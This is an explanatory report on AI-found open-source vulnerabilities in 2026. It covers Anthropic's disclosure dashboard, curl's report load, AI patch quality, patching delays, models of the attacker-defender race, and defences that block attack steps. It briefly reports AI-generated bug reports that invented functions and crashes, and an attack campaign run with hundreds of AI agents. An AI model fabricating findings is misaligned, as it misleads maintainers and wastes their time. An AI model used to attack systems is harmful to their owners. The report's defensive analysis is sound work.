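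Once maintainers release a fix, they can do little to get it installed. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the number of curl installations at perhaps thirty billion, and each affected copy stays vulnerable until someone updates it.

### What happened to Anthropic's other findings

Few reports move this quickly. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that counts, at each step, the possible flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it listed 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17%, and confirmed 6,009 as real. Only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route, and Anthropic says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. It had sent maintainers another 3,225 without an outside check, in some cases because they had asked for all the findings. Maintainers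 had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports sent by both routes and patched 629 of the flaws.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the same page in May, which makes a comparison possible.

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
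| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported findings patched | 6% | 12% |

Over those five months, total reports grew by about 21 a day and total patches by about 3 a day. The share of reported flaws that had a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled.

Maintainers initially patched serious flaws at a somewhat higher rate. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and maintainers had patched 75 of them (14%). Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity. It gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still well within the 90 days that developers normally get. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic can miss those fixes. Many maintainers were also already overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but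 that average presumably excludes the 455 reported flaws that were still unpatched.

Claude's severity ratings are a poor guide to which flaws maintainers should fix first. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If nearly every finding is marked urgent, maintainers have to rank them again themselves.

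### Why 217 is too low a count of fixes

In November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, publicised a much worse figure than Anthropic's 629. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had marked 217 of its 37,966 findings as fixed, and had added only 15 fixes since September.

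The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings below the totals on the dashboard. A new entry shows little more than a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details that lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered them. Anthropic adds severity ratings once it has told the maintainer. It names the project and the flaw only when the disclosure window closes, normally about 45 days after a patch is available. So a flaw patched in October would probably still appear in the ledger as "disclosed".

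Anthropic doesn't explain the difference between its two counts, but the arithmetic supports this reading. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives 4,866 ledger entries as reported and 217 as fixed, which add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's 5,087 reports. Between September and November, the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629, while the ledger's rose by 15. Slow updates to the ledger may have contributed to the difference. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, complained in July that Anthropic had not updated the ledger since its launch, although more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline.

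VulnCheck's own tracking also suggests that 217 is too low. Garrity searched CVE records, GitHub's security advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and the ledger itself, and found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's number. That isn't a count of fixes either, since a CVE records that a flaw exists and some fixes never get a CVE.

The ledger lists 1,654 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Garrity reads them as a result of delay, with other people finding and fixing a flaw while Anthropic's report sits in a queue. Under Anthropic's definition, however, duplicates make extra work for maintainers. In October Anthropic said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports. After it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the total was 3,225,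 so maintainers had probably received more than a thousand redundant reports.

Poireault asked Anthropic to comment on VulnCheck's analysis and had received no answer by 11 November. By the right count, there are nearly three times as many fixes, but seven out of eight reported flaws have no patch.

### Firms that repair their own code

Companies working on their own software have been much faster. Business customers used Claude Security, a scanning tool, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic released it. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the companies owning the code they were fixing. A company's engineers can change its code as soon as they accept that a flaw is real. In an open-source project, an outsider has to write a report that convinces a maintainer, usually a volunteer, who then fits the work in among other duties.

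The 2,100 patches and the 75 are not directly comparable, because the first figure covers flaws of every severity across an unstated number of customers. It also comes from the company that sells the tool. Mozilla's experience with Firefox is better evidence that ownership matters, because Firefox is open source but has paid staff. While Anthropic was still checking its first crashes, a Mozilla researcher asked it to send them all in bulk without validating them. Mozilla could skip validation, the slowest step, because it had people who could sort good reports from bad. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the problems in its next version, Firefox 148.

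### What a report costs the maintainer

Few open-source projects have such people to spare. In February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because so many reports were invented by AI, describing functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. From about March the reports became accurate, and the workload grew. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg's estimate in May that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. By 5 June, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, curl had thirteen CVEs waiting for its next release, more than for any previous release.

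In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that each report takes hours or days because someone has to understand the problem and decide whether an attacker could use it. Good reports take longer than bad ones, which a maintainer can dismiss quickly. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. He listed 28 overloaded projects, including the Linux kernel, Python and Wireshark.

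Stenberg also cited an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them, at half an hour of an engineer's time each, would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

In late October curl enrolled in Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which sends its findings to the maintainers to assess. On 5 November it received 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

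| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a proposed change that would have created a vulnerability | 1 |

The scanner correctly identified a problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but the maintainers considered only 5 (11%) to be vulnerabilities. Anthropic's published rate of 94.2% comes from outside firms and includes real bugs that a maintainer may decline to fix, for instance because they lie in code that attackers can't normally reach, so both figures may be accurate. Other projects may find more of value in such a batch, because curl is unusually well checked and its team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

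Even the harmless bugs created work, and eleven were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote up the results. He thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Yet the same tool found the serious flaw that Tong reported in September. A maintainer who stopped reading its reports would save a lot of time but might miss another serious flaw.

### How often AI-written patches work

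If models can find flaws, they might also write the fixes. In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers at 1Password, a password-manager company, tested this on six flaws in open-source software, including the Linux kernel and Chrome. Keith Hoodlet, a co-author, explained the choice of flaws to Bressers (2026) in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. The flaws were severe, because defenders would want to fix such flaws quickly with a model's help. They were also less than two months old, so the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training. Each complete fix required changes in several places.

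The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, both since superseded. They wrote nine prompts for each flaw, some with wrong information about its cause or how to fix it, and ran every prompt 20 times in each of three setups. With two models and six flaws, that made 6,480 patches. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
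|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most of the failures were incomplete fixes. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that 49.3% of the patches left a way to exploit the flaw, and 2.3% closed it but opened another. More than a third of the patches that worked were fragile. They blocked the route the test attack used but left the dangerous code in place, where a different input might still reach it.

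The deliberately wrong prompts did not lower the average much. With correct guidance, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong. The researchers had expected more than 67%. Their choice of hard flaws matters more than the wrong prompts, since the typical bug in a maintainer's queue needs a smaller change. Stenberg found that a few of the patches attached to the 45 curl reports were almost exactly right, although most needed human work. Critics also told 1Password that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back.

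Each attempt cost between $2 and $3. At a success rate of 26%, a clean patch costs roughly $10 in model fees, if someone can tell which of four candidates is clean. Maintainers have the same difficulty with reports. Anthropic advised the researchers to check patches by running the code instead of only reading it, and to keep human experts as the final reviewers.

### What a published fix tells attackers

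Anyone can compare an open-source project's code before and after a fix, and the changed lines point to the mistake. In Anthropic's tests on Firefox, an open-weight model turned published fixes into working attacks, which showed how little skill this now takes. Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream told Axios that, after a critical flaw was disclosed, an attacker needed nine hours to build a working exploit for it (*AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, 2026).

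Developers have traditionally dealt with this by keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready to install. Secrecy works only while nobody else knows about the flaw, and others are more likely to find it when many people search the same code with similar models. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL vulnerability that AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. If two defenders find the same flaw within months of each other, an attacker may have found it too.

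Since 26 October 2026, the curl team has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. More than 90% of the reports of the last few years fell below high severity. Stenberg says the flood of reports forced the decision. He hopes working in the open will bring in outsiders to help with the work and let them catch incomplete fixes before a release. At present, whenever curl announces a set of fixes, people with AI tools immediately look for omissions in them and similar mistakes in nearby code.

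He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws. The details are public as soon as someone files the report, but the entry in the CVE database appears only with the release, perhaps several weeks later. Many security tools rely on that database to warn their users, so an attacker who reads curl's issue tracker can learn of a flaw before a company that depends on such a tool.

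Some fixes become public but never reach users. Most projects develop new code on a main branch and maintain released versions separately, so a maintainer who fixes a flaw on the main branch has to copy the change to every release the project still supports, which is called backporting. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, describes searching for cases where nobody had backported a fix. He says he found thousands, some of them serious and in well-known projects, but he gives no breakdown.

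The maintainers in these cases usually knew that they were fixing a security flaw, but they forgot to copy the fix to other supported versions, or had set up an automatic process for copying it that they didn't use or that didn't work. It is hard for anyone else to copy the fix, because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Without the copy, even a user who installs every release of an affected version still has the flaw. The public note attached to the change often cites a security advisory by its number, which helped Nisimi find the worst cases and would help an attacker equally. A project can remedy this fairly easily by running the same search on its own history before each release.

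### How long organisations take to install fixes

The best figures on installation come from Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The 2026 edition examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), flaws that attackers have already used and that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists publicly. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the median time to patch one fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38%.

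These figures cover November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they end about six months before Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model. They show that installation was already getting slower before this year's surge in patches, but not how organisations coped with the surge. Exploited flaws were also the most common way into a network for the first time in the report's 19 years, at 31% of known cases, up from 20%.

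Patching slowed even though defenders did more of it. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts instances, meaning one flaw on one machine, in patching data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Instances of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) rose by 78% in a year, from 296 million to 527 million. Organisations closed more of them than ever before, but 35% were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million, had no near-term prospect of a fix.

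Abbasi also reports a median of nine days from detection to closure, unchanged from the year before. This figure and Verizon's 43 days measure different things, so they can both be correct. A company might fix a typical machine in nine days but take six weeks to reach the last one, through which an attacker can still enter. Qualys concludes that only automated patching, which it sells, can keep up. The workload has risen whether or not that conclusion is right.

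Scans from outside company networks give a similar impression. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* describes an analysis by the ratings company Moody's that found at least one KEV visible from the internet at 60% of organisations in 2025. In any given month, nearly 40% had one that was more than 45 days old. These scans miss flaws on internal machines, so the true shares are probably higher.

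### How soon attackers use a flaw

Whether 43 days is too slow depends on when attackers start exploiting a flaw. VulnCheck keeps its own, broader list of exploited flaws and added 495 to it in the first half of 2026. Garrity reports that the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For 23% of the flaws, down from 29% in 2025, attackers had started by the day of publication, when few users could have installed a fix.

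A median organisation would therefore finish patching before attackers had started on the median exploited flaw. This offers limited reassurance, because the two figures come from different lists and are measured from different starting points. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch would also be too late for the roughly 200 flaws that came under attack within 31 days of publication.

The number of early attacks has hardly changed, however. VulnCheck counted 196 flaws attacked within 31 days in 2024 and 194 in 2025 on the same half-year basis, while the number of published CVEs rose by 45% in the latest six months alone. So far attacks have not risen in proportion to the number of published flaws. Attackers have not favoured flaws that AI discovered either. They had exploited 14 of 1,061 such CVEs, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all CVEs. By November VulnCheck had evidence of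 attacks on 2 of the 442 credited to Anthropic.

Garrity concludes that the danger has been overstated relative to the evidence, though he expects the effects to take time to become clear. Evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a CVE is published. The sample is also biased, because a flaw counts as found by AI only if its finder says so. Defenders say so to get the credit, but a criminal who finds a flaw with an open-weight model keeps quiet. If anyone notices the attack, the flaw enters the list without any mention of AI. The 1.3% figure therefore describes flaws that defenders found and usually had time to fix, and is weak evidence about the flaws attackers find.

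### Deadlines by risk, and money for maintainers

If attackers use only one or two flaws in a hundred, defenders gain more from choosing the right patches than from installing all of them a little faster. The US government adopted this approach on 10 June 2026, when CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 to federal agencies. It replaces two older directives and sets the urgency of a fix by four questions:

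1. Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
2. Is the flaw on CISA's list of KEVs?
3. Can an attacker automate the whole exploit?
4. How much control would a successful attack give?

CISA answers the last three questions for every CVE, and each agency answers the first from its own inventory. According to the security company Tenable, the directive assigns each of the 16 possible combinations of answers to one of five deadlines. The shortest is three days, and for the worst cases the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. This check matters because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies may postpone work on low-risk flaws, in some cases until a major change they had already scheduled.

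A three-day deadline is ambitious when the median is 43 days. To make it feasible, the directive lets agencies do less on other flaws, which suits organisations that already have more patches than they can install. But two of the four answers can change without warning, because a flaw joins CISA's list only after someone has seen an attack, and a better model may automate an exploit that used to need an expert. Qualys found that the organisations that patched best didn't wait for the list. Even so, defenders patched only 12% of the instances in 2025 before CISA listed the flaw, down from 17%. The directive binds only federal agencies, though CISA recommends the method to everyone.

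Deadlines for users don't help the maintainers who have to produce the patches. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software, announced $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers assess and fix the reports they are now receiving. The money came from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of which build the models producing the reports. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, calls the grants "a genuine start" and wants similar support for other programmes, such as GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund.

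The sum is small for the task. At the labour costs in Contrast Security's example, it would pay for reviewing the results of about 100 large scans. Divided among the 680 projects to which Anthropic alone had reported flaws by November, it would give each about $18,000.

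## Models of the race between discovery, repair and attack

When attackers and defenders can find the same flaws with the same tools, the outcome depends on how quickly each side acts on what it finds. Researchers have modelled this race with simple equations. The inputs are too uncertain for forecasts, but the models help identify the conditions under which shared tools favour defenders.

### A pool of flaws that refills

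Developers can add new flaws whenever they change a program, so the search for flaws never ends. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, therefore treats the undiscovered flaws in a system as a pool that drains and refills:

dU/dt = η − d − χ

*U* is the number of hidden flaws, and η is the rate at which developers add new ones. The discovery rate is *d*, and χ is the rate at which flaws disappear before anyone finds them, for instance when the owner deletes old code. Discovery depends on how many hidden flaws remain, so *d* = *k*λ*U*, where λ is the share of them that people would find each month without AI and *k* is the factor by which AI speeds up the search. Discovered flaws join a repair queue, and staff can fix only a limited number each month.

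Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws and its developers add 10 a month. Without AI, people find 2% of the hidden flaws each month (λ = 0.02). The developers can repair 50 flaws a month, every finding is real, and no flaws disappear by themselves (χ = 0). The table compares an unaided search (*k* = 1) with one ten times faster (*k* = 10).

| | Hidden flaws, *k* = 1 | Hidden flaws, *k* = 10 | Known flaws awaiting repair, *k* = 10 |
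|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Month 8 | 926 | 242 | 438 |
| Month 12 | 893 | 136 | 384 |
| Month 24 | 809 | 58 | 0 |
| Long run | 500 | 50 | 0 |

The faster search initially finds 200 flaws a month, four times what the team can repair. The backlog grows for about eight months, until discoveries fall to 50 a month, and clears after about two years. The hidden pool then settles at 50 flaws, where discoveries match new flaws (10 / (10 × 0.02) = 50). The unaided search creates no backlog, because it finds only 20 flaws in the first month, but its hidden pool settles at 500 (10 / 0.02 = 500).

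In this example, a backlog forms if AI speeds up the search by more than 2.5 times, since 2.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 50. That limit applies only while the old flaws last. In the long run, the team can keep up as long as developers add fewer than 50 flaws a month, however fast the search is. If they add 60, the backlog grows by 10 a month indefinitely. AI could raise or lower the number of flaws added. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, writes that AI-written software is generally full of vulnerabilities today, but that models are getting better at writing secure code and could scan it during development.

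The backlog makes the faster search look worse than it is. At month 8 the program has 680 unfixed flaws, hidden and known, compared with 926 without AI. But people know about 438 of the 680. This is more dangerous if the reports leak, but matters less if attackers could have found the same flaws anyway.

Faghani's simulations of company networks can't show which effect is larger. His equations assume that undiscovered flaws carry no risk and that only flaws awaiting repair expose a system to attack. Faster discovery can therefore only increase the risk, which is what he finds. This assumption fits poorly when attackers can search the same code with an open-weight model.

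He does account for overload. When findings arrive faster than staff can assess them, staff rank them less accurately, and dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. But he counts only findings that need action towards the load. Staff also have to read reports that turn out not to matter, as curl's maintainers did, so overload may start sooner than his equations imply.

Faghani's simulations use invented data, and one result conflicts with the paper's summary, where he suggests that dividing a network into segments can reduce the spread of an attack more than faster repair does. In his main comparison, the risk score was 0.66 with doubled repair capacity, 0.83 with segmentation and 0.62 with both.

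### Attackers who attract more attackers

A flaw that stays open tends to attract more attackers over time, for instance because one of them publishes an exploit that others copy. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model this as a branching process, in which members of a population produce new members. Each attacker working on a flaw attracts others at a constant rate, exploits the flaw once and leaves. The defender has to discover flaws before patching them, and patches them in the order they were discovered.

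The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both of the following:

- the rate at which the defender discovers flaws
- the effective patching rate, which is the rate at which the defender can patch flaws minus the rate at which new ones appear

In this model, the number of attackers on an open flaw grows exponentially with time, while the chance that the flaw is still open shrinks exponentially. If the growth is faster, the average number of attackers per flaw has no limit, because the few flaws that stay open longest add more and more to it. Most flaws may still see few attacks. In reality the number of machines limits the total, so in practice a small number of neglected flaws could cause most of the damage.

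Cosandal and colleagues then double the capabilities of both sides:

| Rate | Starting point | Both sides doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of attacker activity | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery by the defender | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | No limit |

At the start, attackers attract others at a rate of 0.40 and leave at 0.25, so their activity grows at 0.15. If the rate of attraction doubles to 0.80 and the rate of leaving stays the same, growth rises to 0.55, almost four times as much. Discovery only doubles, so attackers overtake it. Patching is now fast enough, but it doesn't help with flaws the defender hasn't found.

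This outcome depends on which rates AI leaves unchanged. Attackers leave once they have exploited a flaw, so the leaving rate reflects how fast they work, and AI would presumably increase it too. If the leaving rate also doubles, the paper's formula gives about 7 exploits per flaw, compared with the original 34. If new flaws also appear twice as fast, every rate has doubled and the average returns to 34, because the same events happen in half the time. Equal improvements can therefore hurt defenders, help them or make no difference.

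The model also unrealistically assumes that each attacker exploits a flaw only once. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages printers, in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents. The first successful break-in took less than four hours, and the attacker compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. But attackers eventually lose interest in most flaws. In a second version of the model, where a flaw's attraction fades with time, the average number of exploits is always finite.

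In both versions, a defender with a fixed total budget for discovery and patching minimises the average number of exploits by making the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate. For open-source projects that already have many unpatched reports, this result favours spending the next dollar on repair.

### Writing patches faster or installing them faster

These two models treat repair as a single event. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, separate writing a patch from installing it. In their model, the share of machines that attackers can exploit at any moment is the share without a patch multiplied by the chance that an exploit exists.

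Lohn and Jackson took the timings from earlier studies. About 80% of flaws had a patch by the time they became public, and most of the others got one within two months. But only about half of machines had the patch installed after 100 days, while attackers had exploits for about half of flaws within 50 days. In a technical companion, Lohn and Jackson combined these timings for the flaws that became public before a patch existed. The share of machines that could be exploited peaked at 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5% after a year.

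They then changed one stage at a time to see how AI might affect the result.

| Change | Exposed machines after 100 days |
|---|---|
| Developers write patches instantly | About 20% fewer |
| Users install patches five times faster | About 75% fewer |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 60% more |
| Both sides write instantly | 30% more |

The 75% reduction follows from the brief's formulas. Its text gives a decrease of "400 percent", which is impossible but probably means a fourfold reduction. Faster installation helps so much because installation is the slowest stage. Writing patches faster helps less because most patches are ready early anyway, and machines stay exposed until someone installs them.

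Four years later, exploits can arrive within hours, so the rows with instant exploits are closer to present conditions than the 50-day figure. This strengthens the case for faster installation. Suppose an exploit and a patch both exist on the day a flaw becomes public. If the number of unpatched machines halves every 100 days, half are still exposed on day 100. If installation is five times faster, the number halves every 20 days, and about 3% are still exposed by day 100.

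Lohn and Jackson noted that patch installation had been getting faster, but Verizon's figures show that it has slowed recently. They also assumed that patches and exploits appear independently, but a published fix helps attackers write the exploit. Releasing a patch sooner without installing it sooner can therefore bring the attack forward.

Their low estimate for the value of faster patch writing is less well supported. Their model measures time from when a flaw becomes public, so it leaves out flaws that have been reported privately but not yet repaired, like most of those Anthropic has reported to maintainers. If attackers can find those flaws independently, the time needed to write and accept patches matters more than the 2022 results suggest. The model may also overstate the danger, because it treats every machine with an exploitable flaw as exposed, even though attackers never use most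 flaws.

Lohn and Jackson also modelled how discovery slows as the easy flaws run out. The number found per week is *C*/*t*ᵅ, where *C* is the starting rate, *t* is the number of weeks and α measures how quickly a method exhausts what it can find. Fuzzers, tools that feed a program large amounts of random input to make it crash, start at about 86 flaws a week. Their α is 3, so by week ten their rate has fallen below one flaw every ten weeks. People in bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, start at 6 a week, but their α is about 0.4, so they would still find one flaw every two weeks after ten years.

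Lohn and Jackson argued from this that faster tools help defenders, who can use them to find and fix flaws before releasing software. More creative tools, which keep finding new kinds of flaw, might do more harm than good because they would keep producing flaws for attackers to exploit and defenders to fix. Language models seem to be creative in this sense, since Mythos Preview found hundreds of flaws in Firefox after years of human and automated testing. The argument is a reason not to develop such tools, but once attackers can download one, defenders gain nothing by refusing to use it.

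### How often two searches find the same flaw

Patching a flaw hinders attackers only if they have found it or would have found it later. The value of searching for flaws therefore depends on the rediscovery rate, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw. Two studies estimated this rate in 2017, before language models could help find flaws.

The research organisation RAND studied 207 flaws that a private group had collected over 14 years. According to the Black Hat slides on the results, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws per year, and the average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. The chance that outsiders would find and disclose a flaw within the first 90 days was below 1%.

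*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate of rediscovery. Of the 2,679 flaws it examined, nearly all of high or critical severity, 12.7% had been reported to the developer by two different parties. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

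Part of the difference comes from the flaws each study sampled. RAND wanted flaws like those an intelligence agency might keep for its own operations, which are probably harder to find than those reported to developers. The studies also counted different events. RAND counted secret flaws that became public, while Herr and colleagues counted repeated reports of a flaw to its developer, usually in the weeks or months before a patch came out.

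Either method can miss rediscoveries. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's data can't show how often another government found the same flaw and also kept it secret. The data from Herr and colleagues can miss rediscoveries because people had little reason to report a flaw after the patch appeared, and some developers kept poor records. For example, two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

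Searches with AI models overlap much more. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports on running one scanner twice in each of 24 configurations. If both runs found equally many flaws, the reported overlap means that a second run with the same model would find about 50% to 90% of the confirmed security flaws from the first. Together, the runs found 265 flaws, 86% of which were found by at least two models. The best configuration, which used the open-weight GLM-5.3, found 160.

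*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on 95 flaws that other AI systems had already found in real software. Using different models was more effective than rerunning one. The best model rediscovered 65 flaws in four runs for $128, while twelve runs divided among three inexpensive models found 70 for $66. All ten models together found 84.

The overlap is smaller for difficult flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave each of three models three attempts at each of six bugs connected with Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found the intended bug in 5 of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1, and the older open-weight model Kimi K2 in none. Six bugs are too few for a reliable rate, and stronger open-weight models have appeared since, but the result fits the idea that defenders with early access can find some flaws that attackers' models still miss.

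These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from 2017, because the researchers deliberately ran several models on the same code, while real attackers choose their own targets and instructions. Even so, the overlap is high enough that a defender who finds flaws with a popular model and delays fixing them has to expect attackers to find many of them too.

### What happens as both sides search more

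Better tools let both sides search more code for the same money. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who benefits if attackers and defenders increase their efforts together. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*, each at random. The expected number that only the attackers know is:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

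If attackers and defenders put equal effort into searching for 100 flaws and each find 10, attackers can expect to have 9 that defenders have missed. If each side finds 50, attackers can expect to have 25. If each side finds 90, the number falls to 9, and if both find everything, it is zero. More searching by both sides thus favours attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and then favours defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low levels of searching, it agrees with an older argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that defenders achieve little by looking for flaws because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones.

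In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin calls the same change a move from sparse to dense searching. His best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed, which would mean that code is already past the halfway point.

Garfinkel and Dafoe made three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, no new flaws appear, and discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left to find. They found that the basic pattern still holds when the first and third are relaxed, and that correlated discoveries help the defender. Their formula also assumes that defenders immediately neutralise every flaw they find, and this assumption matters more today.

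To account for slow repair, let *p* be the share of the flaws defenders find that have a patch installed before attackers can use them. Attackers then have *A* × (1 − *pD*/*N*) usable flaws. The table again assumes 100 flaws and equal effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders repair all findings | If they repair 80% | If they repair 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
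| 50 | 25 | 30 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 88 |

The last column uses 12%, the share of Anthropic's reported flaws that maintainers had patched by November. That share may rise as they work through the queue, but it doesn't account for users who haven't installed the patches. At 12%, every increase in searching gives attackers more usable flaws. The balance shifts towards defenders only if they repair in time more than half of the flaws they find.

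Finding the same flaws as attackers helps defenders little when repair is slow. If each side finds 50 flaws and 40 are the same, attackers have 10 usable flaws when defenders repair everything they find, but about 45 when defenders repair only 12%. Chauvin can therefore expect AI to favour defenders in the long run and still predict a difficult 2026 and 2027, when users will be slow to install patches for newly found flaws.

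None of these models distinguishes systems that will eventually get patched from those that never will. In Lohn and Jackson's equations, every machine eventually gets the patch. But owners rarely or never update many internet-connected devices and industrial systems, and some of these systems can't accept updates. Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on older software if defenders can find its flaws but not reliably patch them. For systems that never get patched, *p* is zero, and better discovery tools help only the attacker unless the owner can block the attack some other way.

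## Protecting systems whose flaws stay open

An attacker who exploits a flaw often gains control of only one program on one machine and needs more steps to reach anything valuable. An owner who can't remove the flaw can still block one of those steps. In May, Anthropic recommended controls of this kind, such as stricter default settings and detailed logs, because they don't depend on any single patch arriving in time.

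### Which step each defence blocks

In 2017, intruders stole records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how Equifax patched a flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications, within days of a warning but overlooked one old application. The intruders attacked that application two months later, and Equifax took 76 days to notice the breach.

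*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) uses a small test network that resembles this case, with two web servers that have a similar Struts flaw and four databases of personal data. An AI attacker sends a crafted request that lets it run commands on a web server. There it finds login keys that also open the databases, and it takes full control of each database machine because nobody has changed the default password. Six defences could interrupt an attack like this.

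| Defence | Step it blocks | Effect in this network |
|---|---|---|
| Removing services from the internet | Reaching the flaw | Outsiders can't send requests to the web servers |
| Sandboxing (confining a program to what it needs) | Getting from the program to the rest of the machine | The attacker controls the web application but can't read the login keys |
| Dividing the network | Moving to other machines | The web servers can query the databases but can't log in to them |
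| Limiting privileges | Taking full control of a machine | The stolen keys open accounts with few rights |
| Logging and response | Staying long enough to finish | Staff notice an odd login and cut off the server |
| Tested backups | Extorting money for locked or deleted data | The company restores its data, although the thief keeps a copy |

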